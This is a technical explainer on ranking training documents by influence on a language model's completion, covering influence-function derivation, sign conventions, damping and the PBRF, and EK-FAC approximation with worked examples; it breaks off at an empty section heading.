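# Ranking Training Documents by Their Influence on a Language Model's Completion

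## The question an influence ranking tries to answer

An influence ranking orders documents from a language model's training data by an estimate of how much each one raised or lowered the probability of a particular piece of text, usually something the model wrote. Documents that made the text more likely are at the top, those that made it less likely are at the bottom, and those in between have scores near zero. The estimates come from influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s that machine learning researchers have since adapted to models with billions of parameters.

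When a model correctly works out (7 − 4) × 7, that exact problem may have appeared in its training data, or the model may have learned the procedure from many pages with other numbers. The answer is the same either way, but a ranking of influential documents could help distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic describes the general case in *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of its own research. If a model spliced its replies together from training text, the influential documents should express nearly the same thoughts as the reply, whereas documents related only by theme would suggest that the model had acquired broader concepts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also mentions practical uses such as debugging, choosing training data, and paying its rights holders.

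### What the model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text someone supplies is the prompt, the text that follows is the completion, and the two together are a query. The probability of a whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. If a completion has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, its probability is 0.05.

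Products of hundreds of such numbers become too small to handle, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn products into sums. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and the unit is the nat. Adding one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72, so raising a completion's log-probability from −3.0 to −2.0 raises its probability from 0.05 to about 0.14. Adding 0.01 nats multiplies the probability by only 1.01.

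The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the training program runs a batch of documents through the model and computes the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next. The loss is low when the model gave those tokens high probability. The program then computes the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Later steps move the same parameters again, and the finished model contains no record of what each document contributed.

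### The leave-one-out question

An influence ranking tries to answer the leave-one-out question of how a completion's probability would change if a given document had not been in the training data. The obvious way to find out is to remove the document, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the completion's log-probability in the two models. If the completion has probability 0.050 with the document and 0.049 without it, the document raised its log-probability by about 0.02 nats. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, prefer to ask what adding another copy of the document would do. For small enough changes in the document's weight, the effects of adding and removing it are equal in size and opposite in sign.

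Nobody can retrain a modern model once for every document in its training data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its makers published both the data and the costs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent. Around 47 of those days went on pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed it. Repeating those 47 days once per document would take the same cluster about 500 million years.

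The experiment is possible at toy scale, but it still takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on cheaper attribution methods, includes one with GPT2-small, a small model from 2019, and only 1,024 training sequences. Two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, and that noise can hide the effect of a single sequence, so the experiment averaged over 50 random seeds. Each seed needed one run on the full data and 50 runs with one sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 runs to measure 50 of the 1,024 sequences. Leaving out many documents at once reduces the number of runs, but researchers still need hundreds of retrainings, according to *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods.

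Leave-one-out retraining has problems that more money would not solve. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to chance variation between runs and can miss the combined effect of a group of documents. If a model learned a fact only from 400 pages that all state it, removing any one page leaves 399, so each page may have an effect close to zero. A small leave-one-out effect therefore does not show that a document's content was unimportant, because other documents may have contained the same content.

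### From robust statistics to language models

Influence functions use calculus to estimate a document's influence without retraining the model. The analyst uses the finished model to calculate how its parameters would shift if the document's weight in the training loss changed slightly, then extrapolates to removing the document or adding a full extra copy. The calculation requires only gradients and the curvature of the loss around the final parameters.

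The idea goes back to Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, who studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", the rate at which an estimate moves when an observation at some point gains a little weight. An average moves further the more extreme the observation is, while a median is barely affected by how extreme it is. Statisticians can use such differences to identify which estimates a few bad observations can spoil. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique into deep learning. For one misclassified image of a handwritten digit, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, removed each in turn, retrained, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The model in that test was a logistic regression, a well-behaved case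 that the theory covers, unlike large neural networks.

Influence functions required so much computation that before 2023 the largest model anyone had applied them to was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC, a factored approximation of the loss curvature. They acknowledged two weaknesses. Earlier work had found that influence functions for neural networks were a poor match for the retraining question that motivated them, and the team could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so it probably missed some documents more influential than those it showed. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to study both the top and the bottom of the rankings. They scored 5 million documents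 of 512 tokens each and ordered them from most positive to most negative, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions on each of two models. These documents were their candidate pool, the part of the corpus that receives scores, and a document outside the pool cannot appear in the ranking, however much it mattered in training.

### Resemblance, factual support and influence

Readers of the top documents in an influence ranking will look for a connection between those documents and the completion, and they can easily mistake one kind of connection for another. For example, an invented query might have the prompt "The architect of the Tarnwick lighthouse was" and the completion "Agnes Dunmore".

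A local newspaper reports that the Tarnwick lighthouse was shut on Sunday, while the Dunmore Arms across the road, the work of a Leeds architect, stayed open. This document shares nearly all the query's important words but contains no hint of who built the lighthouse.

An obituary of Agnes Dunmore mentions that she drew the plans for the harbour light at Tarnwick. This supports the fact that she was the lighthouse's architect, though the obituary never uses the words "architect" or "lighthouse".

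A directory of Victorian engineers names a Robert Dunmore as the architect of two lighthouses on a different coast. It does not mention Tarnwick or Agnes. But training on it could well make the model more likely to write "Dunmore" somewhere after "the architect of the lighthouse was", and if so, the directory influences this completion.

One document can resemble a completion, support it factually and influence it. A reader can check resemblance and factual support from the text alone, but influence also depends on the model. In their plain-language account of the work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compare their two models, of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, which were trained on the same data. Across 36 prompts given to both, the correlation between the two models' scores for the same 5 million documents averaged 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for "What is the capital of Belgium?", where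 the two completions were identical. Some of this disagreement may be error in the estimates, but correlations this low make it unlikely that influence is a fixed property of a document and a question.

The standard measure of resemblance is BM25, a keyword search formula from the 1990s whose theory Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out at length. It adds up a contribution from each query word $q$ that occurs in document $D$:

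$$\text{BM25}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(q,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and a longer document scores lower for the same word counts. IDF(q) gives rarer words more weight. In a pool of 5 million documents, a word that occurs in 500,000 of them has a weight of about 2.3, and a name that occurs in only 50 has a weight of about 11.5. "Tarnwick" would therefore count for far more than "architect", and the newspaper notice would rank high. BM25 ignores word order and doesn't use a language model. It is a natural baseline because an influence method that only reproduced its ranking would use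 more computation to get the same result as a keyword search.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured how much these relations differ in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of 365 million web passages. For each of about 5,400 factual prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", they retrieved ten passages with BM25 and ten with TrackStar, their own influence method, which compares compressed and rescaled gradients. BM25 was better at finding passages that contain the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 against 0.338 for TrackStar. A score of 1 means that the top-ranked passage always contains the fact, and a method would score 0.5 if the first passage containing it were always ranked second.

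The order reversed when they tested influence. They trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average gain was 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, labels identified the sentences that contained each fact. Those sentences produced a gain of 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. One extra step at the end of training is a weaker test than retraining without the passage. A passage adds little once the model knows the fact, so the figures may understate the earlier influence of passages that contain it.

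One of their cases resembles the invented directory. The model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the top-ranked passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing from the association between names and nationalities.

Resemblance can also distort influence estimates. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up functions that always return a fixed value, so only the documents about a function could have supplied the answer to a question about it. They then added an equal number of distractors, which had exactly the same format as the test questions but were about an irrelevant function. With the distractors present, TRAK, one of the gradient-based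 methods they tried, recovered almost none of the true source documents. BM25 still found them, because each function had a distinctive name that appeared in both its documents and the question. Yu and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks had put BM25 ahead of influence methods in some setups and behind them in others. How well BM25 compares seems to depend a good deal on whether the documents that matter contain a rare word from the query.

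## The influence score, its sign and its size

The formula for an influence score follows from a few steps of calculus, assuming that training has found the unique parameters with the lowest possible loss. No large language model meets this assumption, but a slightly altered version of the formula still has a clear meaning.

### From a document's weight to its score

Suppose the training data consist of $N$ documents, and let $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ be the loss of document $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$, summed over the document's tokens. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss:

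$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)$$

Now give one document $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters then depend on that weight:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal{J}(\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

Every document already has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so $\epsilon=1/N$ adds a second copy of $z$ and $\epsilon=-1/N$ removes the document. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for any small $\epsilon$

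$$\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0$$

The left-hand side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon=0$ that derivative is

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\star)=0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It is the curvature matrix of this derivation. The algebra takes for granted that the optimum moves smoothly with $\epsilon$. The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, guarantees this as long as $H$ has an inverse. Multiplying by that inverse gives the rate at which the parameters move:

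$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\star)$$

Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the query's completion given its prompt. The chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in $f$:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\star)$$

This formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's loss gradient gives the rate at which its loss would rise as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the formula has a minus sign. If the model already predicts a document almost perfectly, this gradient is close to zero and the document usually has little influence.

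The inverse curvature matrix converts the document's gradient into a shift of the optimum. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the average loss curves steeply, a small move raises that loss a lot, so the optimum barely shifts. A gradient component of 0.1 shifts the optimum at a rate of 0.01 in a direction with curvature 10, and at a rate of 10 in a direction with curvature 0.01.

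The query gradient gives the rate at which the completion's log-probability changes as each parameter increases. Multiplying each rate by the document's shift in that parameter and adding the products gives the document's effect on the log-probability. A document can shift the parameters a long way and still have no influence on a particular query if the shift is in directions that don't affect that query's completion.

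### What a score of 1 means

The raw score, $\mathcal{I}_f(z)$, is a rate per unit of weight. One copy of a document has a weight of $1/N$, so the estimated effect of adding a copy is $\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$. This is the influence score, measured in nats. An influence score of 1 means that the whole completion gains one nat, which averages 0.005 nats per token for a completion of 200 tokens.

Published scores often use other scales. Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the completion's information content, which is its negative log-probability, to compare completions of different lengths. If a completion has a log-probability of −40, an influence score of 0.2 becomes 0.005 per nat. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the factor $1/N$. Neither change affects the order of documents for a given query. But Sindlinger and colleagues also scale all gradients to equal length, after correcting them for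 curvature, so that a few large ones don't dominate. This can change the order, because it divides each document's score by a different number. The resulting score lies between −1 and 1 and can't be read directly in nats.

### Which sign means helpful

The derivation above uses the completion's log-probability and adds weight to the document, so a positive score means that the document makes the completion more likely. Grosse and colleagues use this convention. Other papers use the completion's loss, which is minus its log-probability, or calculate the effect of removing the document. Either change alone reverses the sign. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) makes both changes, which leaves the sign the same as here.

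| Work | Quantity measured | Change to the document | Sign for a helpful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | log-probability | add a copy | positive |
| Koh and Liang | loss | add weight | negative |
| Bae and colleagues | loss | remove | positive |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | loss | remove | positive |

Koh and Liang put an extra minus sign in front of their scores when they show the most helpful training images, so the formula and the figures can have opposite signs even within one paper. Ruis and colleagues interpret a positive score as a gain in log-probability, but their formula begins with a minus sign and they name the cross-entropy loss as the function they differentiate, which taken literally would give the opposite sign. The safest way to check the sign is to find a document that obviously supports the completion and see which end of the ranking it is on.

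### A worked example with counts

A model that only counts tokens is a good test of the formula because it is trivial to retrain. The example corpus has 1,000 documents, each made up of the same context and one further token. The token is A in 500 documents, B in 300 and C in 200. The model has three parameters, one logit for each token, and it turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Loss is lowest when these probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The query is the context followed by A.

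With the parameters in the order A, B, C, the query gradient is $(0.5,-0.3,-0.2)$. Raising A's logit makes A more likely, and raising either of the others makes it less likely. The loss gradients are $(-0.5,0.3,0.2)$ for a document with A, $(0.5,-0.7,0.2)$ for one with B and $(0.5,0.3,-0.8)$ for one with C. The curvature matrix is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.15&-0.10\\-0.15&0.21&-0.06\\-0.10&-0.06&0.16\end{pmatrix}$$

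Every row of the matrix sums to zero, so the matrix is singular (it has no inverse). Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss is flat in that direction. A pseudo-inverse can be used instead, which inverts the matrix only in the directions that have curvature and ignores the flat one. Ignoring it loses no information here, because the entries of each gradient also sum to zero, so no gradient has a component in the flat direction.

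Applying the pseudo-inverse means finding a vector that $H$ maps to the query gradient. One such vector is $(2,0,0)$, and adding the same constant to all its entries would not change the scores. The raw score is the negative dot product of this vector and a document's loss gradient, which is $-2\times(-0.5)=+1$ for a document with A and $-2\times0.5=-1$ for a document with B or C. Dividing by 1,000 gives influence scores of +0.001 and −0.001 nats.

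Recounting confirms this. After one more A, the model's probability for A is 501/1001. After one more B or C, it is 500/1001.

| Added document | Raw score with curvature | Influence score (nats) | Change found by recounting (nats) | Raw score without curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.001 | +0.0009985 | +0.38 |
| B | −1 | −0.001 | −0.0009995 | −0.42 |
| C | −1 | −0.001 | −0.0009995 | −0.32 |

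Documents with B or C have negative scores only because they contain a competing continuation, not because anything is wrong with them.

The last column of the table is gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature matrix and multiplies the two gradients. Its signs are correct, but it scores a B document as more harmful than a C document, although either one lowers the probability of A by the same amount. A plain gradient step on a B document lowers A's logit by 0.5 units and C's by 0.2, which changes the ratio of A to C even though the document contains no evidence about that ratio. The curvature correction accounts for the other 1,000 documents, which keep the ratio unchanged.

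Koh and Liang found a more serious version of this error in a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the curvature matrix, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful for recognising a test image of a 7. When they included it, many of those training images turned out to be harmful.

The formula also agrees with the recount only when the change is small. Suppose A had followed the context only once in 1,000 documents. That document's raw score would be 999, which predicts that a second copy would raise the log-probability of A by 0.999 nats. Recounting gives a gain of 0.69 nats. Removing the document would reduce the probability of A to zero, an infinite drop in log-probability, whereas the formula predicts a loss of 0.999 nats. When a document is nearly the only source of a completion, adding and removing it no longer have roughly equal and opposite effects.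 The error from this straight-line extrapolation also grows when many documents are removed together, and Bae and colleagues found that it rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the training data.

### Why the derivation fails for real networks

The counting model has one flat direction, but a large network has many, because it has so many parameters that whole families of settings can fit the data equally well. There is then no unique optimum, and the one training reaches depends on where it started. We can't tell from the derivative at one solution whether a fresh run would reach a different one.

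Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save computation or to prevent overfitting. The gradient of the average loss is then not zero, so the equation that the derivation starts from doesn't hold. More training would change the model even if the document stayed the same. Bae and colleagues point out that leave-one-out retraining of an unfinished network therefore largely measures the effect of training for longer.

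Away from a minimum, the loss can also curve downwards in some directions. The curvature matrix then has negative eigenvalues, where each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the matrix's principal directions. Dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses that direction's contribution to the score, so a push that should raise the completion's probability counts as lowering it. Dividing by an eigenvalue close to zero makes the contribution very large.

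### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

To avoid negative curvature, researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix:

$$G=\frac{J_1^\top K_1J_1+\dots+J_N^\top K_NJ_N}{N}$$

For document $i$, the matrix $J_i$ contains the rate at which each of the network's outputs, the logits for the possible next tokens, changes with each parameter. $K_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those logits. At each token position, it has the same form as the three-by-three matrix in the counting example, where the parameters were the logits. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps this curvature but treats the logits as a linear function of the parameters. A language model's loss never curves downwards as a function of its logits, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues.

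It can still have zero eigenvalues, and damping deals with those. Damping means adding a small constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, which turns $G$ into $G+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. All the eigenvalues are then positive and the inverse exists. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a review, recommends this combination because it works even when training has stopped early. The usual raw score for a neural network is therefore

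$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^s)$$

where $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at which training actually stopped.

The scores depend on $\lambda$. Grosse and colleagues set it, separately for each layer, to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. In the counting example the eigenvalues are 0, 0.23 and 0.39, so the same rule gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.021. The raw scores become +0.95 for A, −0.96 for B and −0.94 for C. The damping shrinks them slightly and brings back a little of the false difference between B and C. As $\lambda$ grows, it outweighs the curvature, and the proportions between the scores approach those of gradient similarity. With a small $\lambda$ the scores stay close to the correct ones, but directions that are almost flat affect them strongly, and so do errors in estimating those directions.

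### The question that the altered formula answers

These changes look like numerical patches, and they leave it unclear what the altered formula estimates. Bae and colleagues found a training problem for which it is the correct derivative. They call the solution of that problem the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With weight added to the document, as in the derivation above, it is

$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

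Here $h(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output on training input $x_i$. The first term penalises departures from the trained model's predictions on its training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new outputs, minus the loss at the old outputs, minus the change that a linear extrapolation from the old outputs would predict. In a language model, this equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new next-token probabilities are from the old ones. The token that actually came next cancels out. Bae and colleagues explain that this amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real labels.

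The middle term gives the document extra weight, which pulls the parameters towards values that predict it better. The last term penalises the distance between the new parameters and the trained ones, and its strength $\lambda$ is the damping constant. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reaches the same interpretation of damping using a probability distribution over parameters instead of a single optimum. There, the strength of the pull towards the trained parameters replaces $\lambda$.

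*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, sketches why this construction works. Neither penalty can be negative, and both are zero at $\theta^s$. At $\epsilon=0$, the trained parameters therefore solve this problem exactly, even though they do not minimise the training loss. This restores the equation the original derivation needed, and the same steps now give $G+\lambda I$ in place of $H$. The Gauss-Newton matrix is exact here because the divergence has zero slope with respect to the outputs at $\theta^s$, so the curvature of the map from parameters to outputs contributes nothing. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped score as the exact influence for a different object rather than an approximate influence for the original one.

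The PBRF measures how the completion's log-probability would change if the finished model's parameters moved to better predict one more copy of the document, while the parameters and the model's other predictions stayed close to where they were. Leave-one-out retraining instead shows what the model would have become if it had never seen the document.

Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Three arise because influence estimates approximate a different training procedure, one that starts from the trained parameters instead of from scratch, penalises distance from those parameters, and preserves the current predictions instead of continuing to train. The other two are approximation errors, one from straight-line extrapolation and one from approximate matrix inversion. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch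 on every task. In a two-layer language model, the largest part arose because training had not converged.

They also compared predicted changes in test loss for five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The influence estimates had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch and 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. Rank correlations with the PBRF, which matter more for ordering documents, varied more, falling to 0.52 for one network. The networks were small, and the experiments deleted only 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time.

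This is good evidence that the formula approximates the PBRF accurately, but it does not show that the PBRF is the right quantity to estimate. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that ignoring the effects of longer training is even an advantage. But someone deciding how much to pay a rights holder may well want to know what the model would have been like if trained without the work, and the PBRF can differ from that. Grosse and colleagues, who used the PBRF to check their own estimates, left open how well it reflects the training phenomena they cared about. They expected it to miss strongly nonlinear ones, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network or a global rearrangement of what it has learned. A document that mattered because it changed the course of training early on could score near zero.

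Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, justify influence functions differently. They begin with unrolled differentiation, which follows an actual training run and calculates, step by step, how changing one document's weight would alter the final parameters. This tends to predict the effects of data changes better than influence functions do, but it takes much more computation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the results of unrolled differentiation when training runs for long enough, even if the loss has more than one minimum.

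This approach also accounts for chance variation between training runs, so it treats the effect of removing a document as a change in the distribution of possible models. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one particular data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, so a ranking by average effect would place that second point too low.

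## Computing scores for large models and large corpora

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a gradient is a list of 7 billion numbers, and the curvature matrix has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes per entry, the matrix would fill about 100 exabytes, far too much to store or invert. Each document in the candidate pool also needs its own gradient. Practical methods approximate the matrix and reduce the computation needed for the documents, and these shortcuts affect which documents rank highest.

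### The order of the calculation

In the formula for the score, the inverse curvature matrix stands between the query gradient and the document gradient, so an analyst can multiply it by either one first. There are far fewer queries than documents, so Grosse and colleagues start with the queries:

1. Fit an approximate curvature matrix to a sample of the training data. One fit serves every later query to the same model.
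2. For each query, compute the gradient of the completion's log-probability and multiply it by the inverse of the damped curvature matrix. Researchers call this preconditioning the gradient.
3. Run each document in the candidate pool through the model once and compute the gradient of its loss.
4. Take the inner product of that gradient with every preconditioned query gradient, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Reverse the sign and divide by the number of training documents to get the influence score in nats.
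5. For each query, sort the documents from the highest score to the lowest.

In the counting example, the vector (2, 0, 0) was the preconditioned query gradient, and each document then needed only one inner product. With 80 queries and 5 million documents, preconditioning the query gradients instead of the document gradients takes 80 multiplications by the inverse matrix rather than 5 million.

### Iterative solvers and gradient similarity

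Koh and Liang never wrote the curvature matrix down. A program can multiply the matrix by a vector without forming it, at roughly the cost of a gradient. LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, uses many such multiplications to approximate the effect of the inverse. To precondition a vector $v$, it starts with $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}$$

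with a fresh estimate of $G$ from a small batch of data at each step. The constant $\alpha$ has to be small enough to keep the numbers from growing without limit. Once $r$ stops changing, $\alpha(G+\lambda I)r=v$, so $\alpha r$ is the preconditioned vector. In one dimension, with $v=1$, $\alpha=1$ and a damped curvature of 0.5, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5.

Flat directions take much longer to converge. If the damped curvature is 0.001, each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, and a larger $\alpha$ would make the steepest directions diverge. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps for an accurate answer, and it must be rerun for every query.

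Gradient similarity avoids this computation by leaving out the curvature matrix. TracIn, a related method, adds up gradient similarities at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), weighting each by the learning rate (the size of the training steps) at that point. It uses this weighting because a training step on a document changes the query's loss by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. Ruis and colleagues point out that with only the final checkpoint, TracIn reduces to gradient similarity multiplied by a constant.

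### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) replaces the curvature matrix with one whose structure is simple enough that it can be inverted once and reused. Grosse and colleagues apply it to a model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treat the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed.

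The method first assumes that different weight matrices don't interact, so each has its own curvature matrix. For a weight matrix with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, let $a$ be the vector of inputs at one token position and $g$ the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the outputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is $ga^\top$, so each entry is one output gradient times one input.

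For a language model, each entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix is the average product of two entries in such gradients, provided that the program samples the next tokens from the model's own predictions. Using the tokens that actually came next would give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

The second assumption is that the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients. The average of their products is then the product of two averages:

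$$G_\ell\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 285 million. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so a program only has to invert the two smaller matrices. The method so far is K-FAC, an older method that researchers developed to speed up training.

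EK-FAC then computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, with the eigenvectors as the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. Pairing each eigenvector of $A$ with each eigenvector of $S$ gives $MP$ directions for the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the curvature along each one by projecting sampled gradients onto it and averaging the squared projections.

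A layer with one input and one output shows why this helps. Suppose the input is 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, and the output gradient is +1 or −1 where the input is 0, and 0 elsewhere. The average squared input and the average squared output gradient are both 0.5, so K-FAC multiplies them and estimates a curvature of 0.25. But the weight's gradient is the input times the output gradient, which is zero on every token, so EK-FAC measures a curvature of zero.

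The refit also accounts for correlations between tokens. A document's gradient is a sum of one term per token. If 512 terms were independent, the average square of their sum would be 512 times that of a single term, and if they were identical, it would be 512² times. Grosse and colleagues expect the correlation to vary by direction, since the terms may be nearly independent along directions related to grammar but not along those related to topic. They fit $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then refit the eigenvalues with gradients summed over each document's tokens. This corrects the size of the curvature along each direction, though the directions themselves may still be wrong.

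Damping adds $\lambda$ to each refitted eigenvalue. If $V$ is the layer's part of the query gradient, written as a $P\times M$ matrix, the preconditioned version is

$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top VQ_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^\top$$

where $\Lambda$ holds the refitted eigenvalues in a matrix of the same shape and the division is entry by entry. The program rotates the gradient into the paired directions, divides, and rotates it back.

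For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, the eigenvectors and refitted eigenvalues take 5.25 times as much memory as the weights. Ruis and colleagues estimated about 70 billion curvature numbers for their 7-billion-parameter model and about 320 billion for their 35-billion-parameter model, using 100,000 documents for each model. To make the eigendecompositions manageable, they split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks for the smaller model and four for the larger, ignoring correlations between blocks.

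Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, an influence score is a sum of one contribution per layer, and each contribution is a sum over the document's tokens. Analysts use the token contributions to find the influential part of a document. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library of the same name, gives an example. The query is a statement that the plain maskray, a stingray, feeds on caridean shrimp, with "shrimp" as the completion, and the document describes the animal's diet. Gradient similarity gives the highest token score to a fragment of "hunts", whereas EK-FAC's scores are concentrated on "of caridean", the words just before "shrimp".

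A token's score relates to predicting the next token, so the highlighted word is usually the one before the word that mattered. Grosse and colleagues warn that a model may gather information from a whole passage at a punctuation mark. The mark could then receive a high score even though removing it would change little.

### Checks against slower methods

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the proximal Bregman response function, the quantity that the damped formula approximates. They used small regression and image classification networks, and a language model with 810 million parameters. They trained the small networks on the response function's own objective until convergence. For the language model, they could only approximate the response function by training for many steps, so the reference contains some error. On every task, EK-FAC correlated with the reference about as well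 as LiSSA did, and both correlated better than gradient similarity. The team then used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters, where nobody has made the same comparison.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published exact figures for a much smaller language model, with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers. They scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries and used conjugate gradient, another iterative solver, as the reference.

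| Method | Rank correlation with reference | One-off preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | reference | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.52 | 68 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |

EK-FAC takes less compute than conjugate gradient from the fifth query on. But a rank correlation of 0.61 still leaves a lot of disagreement about the order of the documents. The test also measures only the approximation of the inverse, not whether the scores predict the effects of retraining.

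### The cost of document gradients

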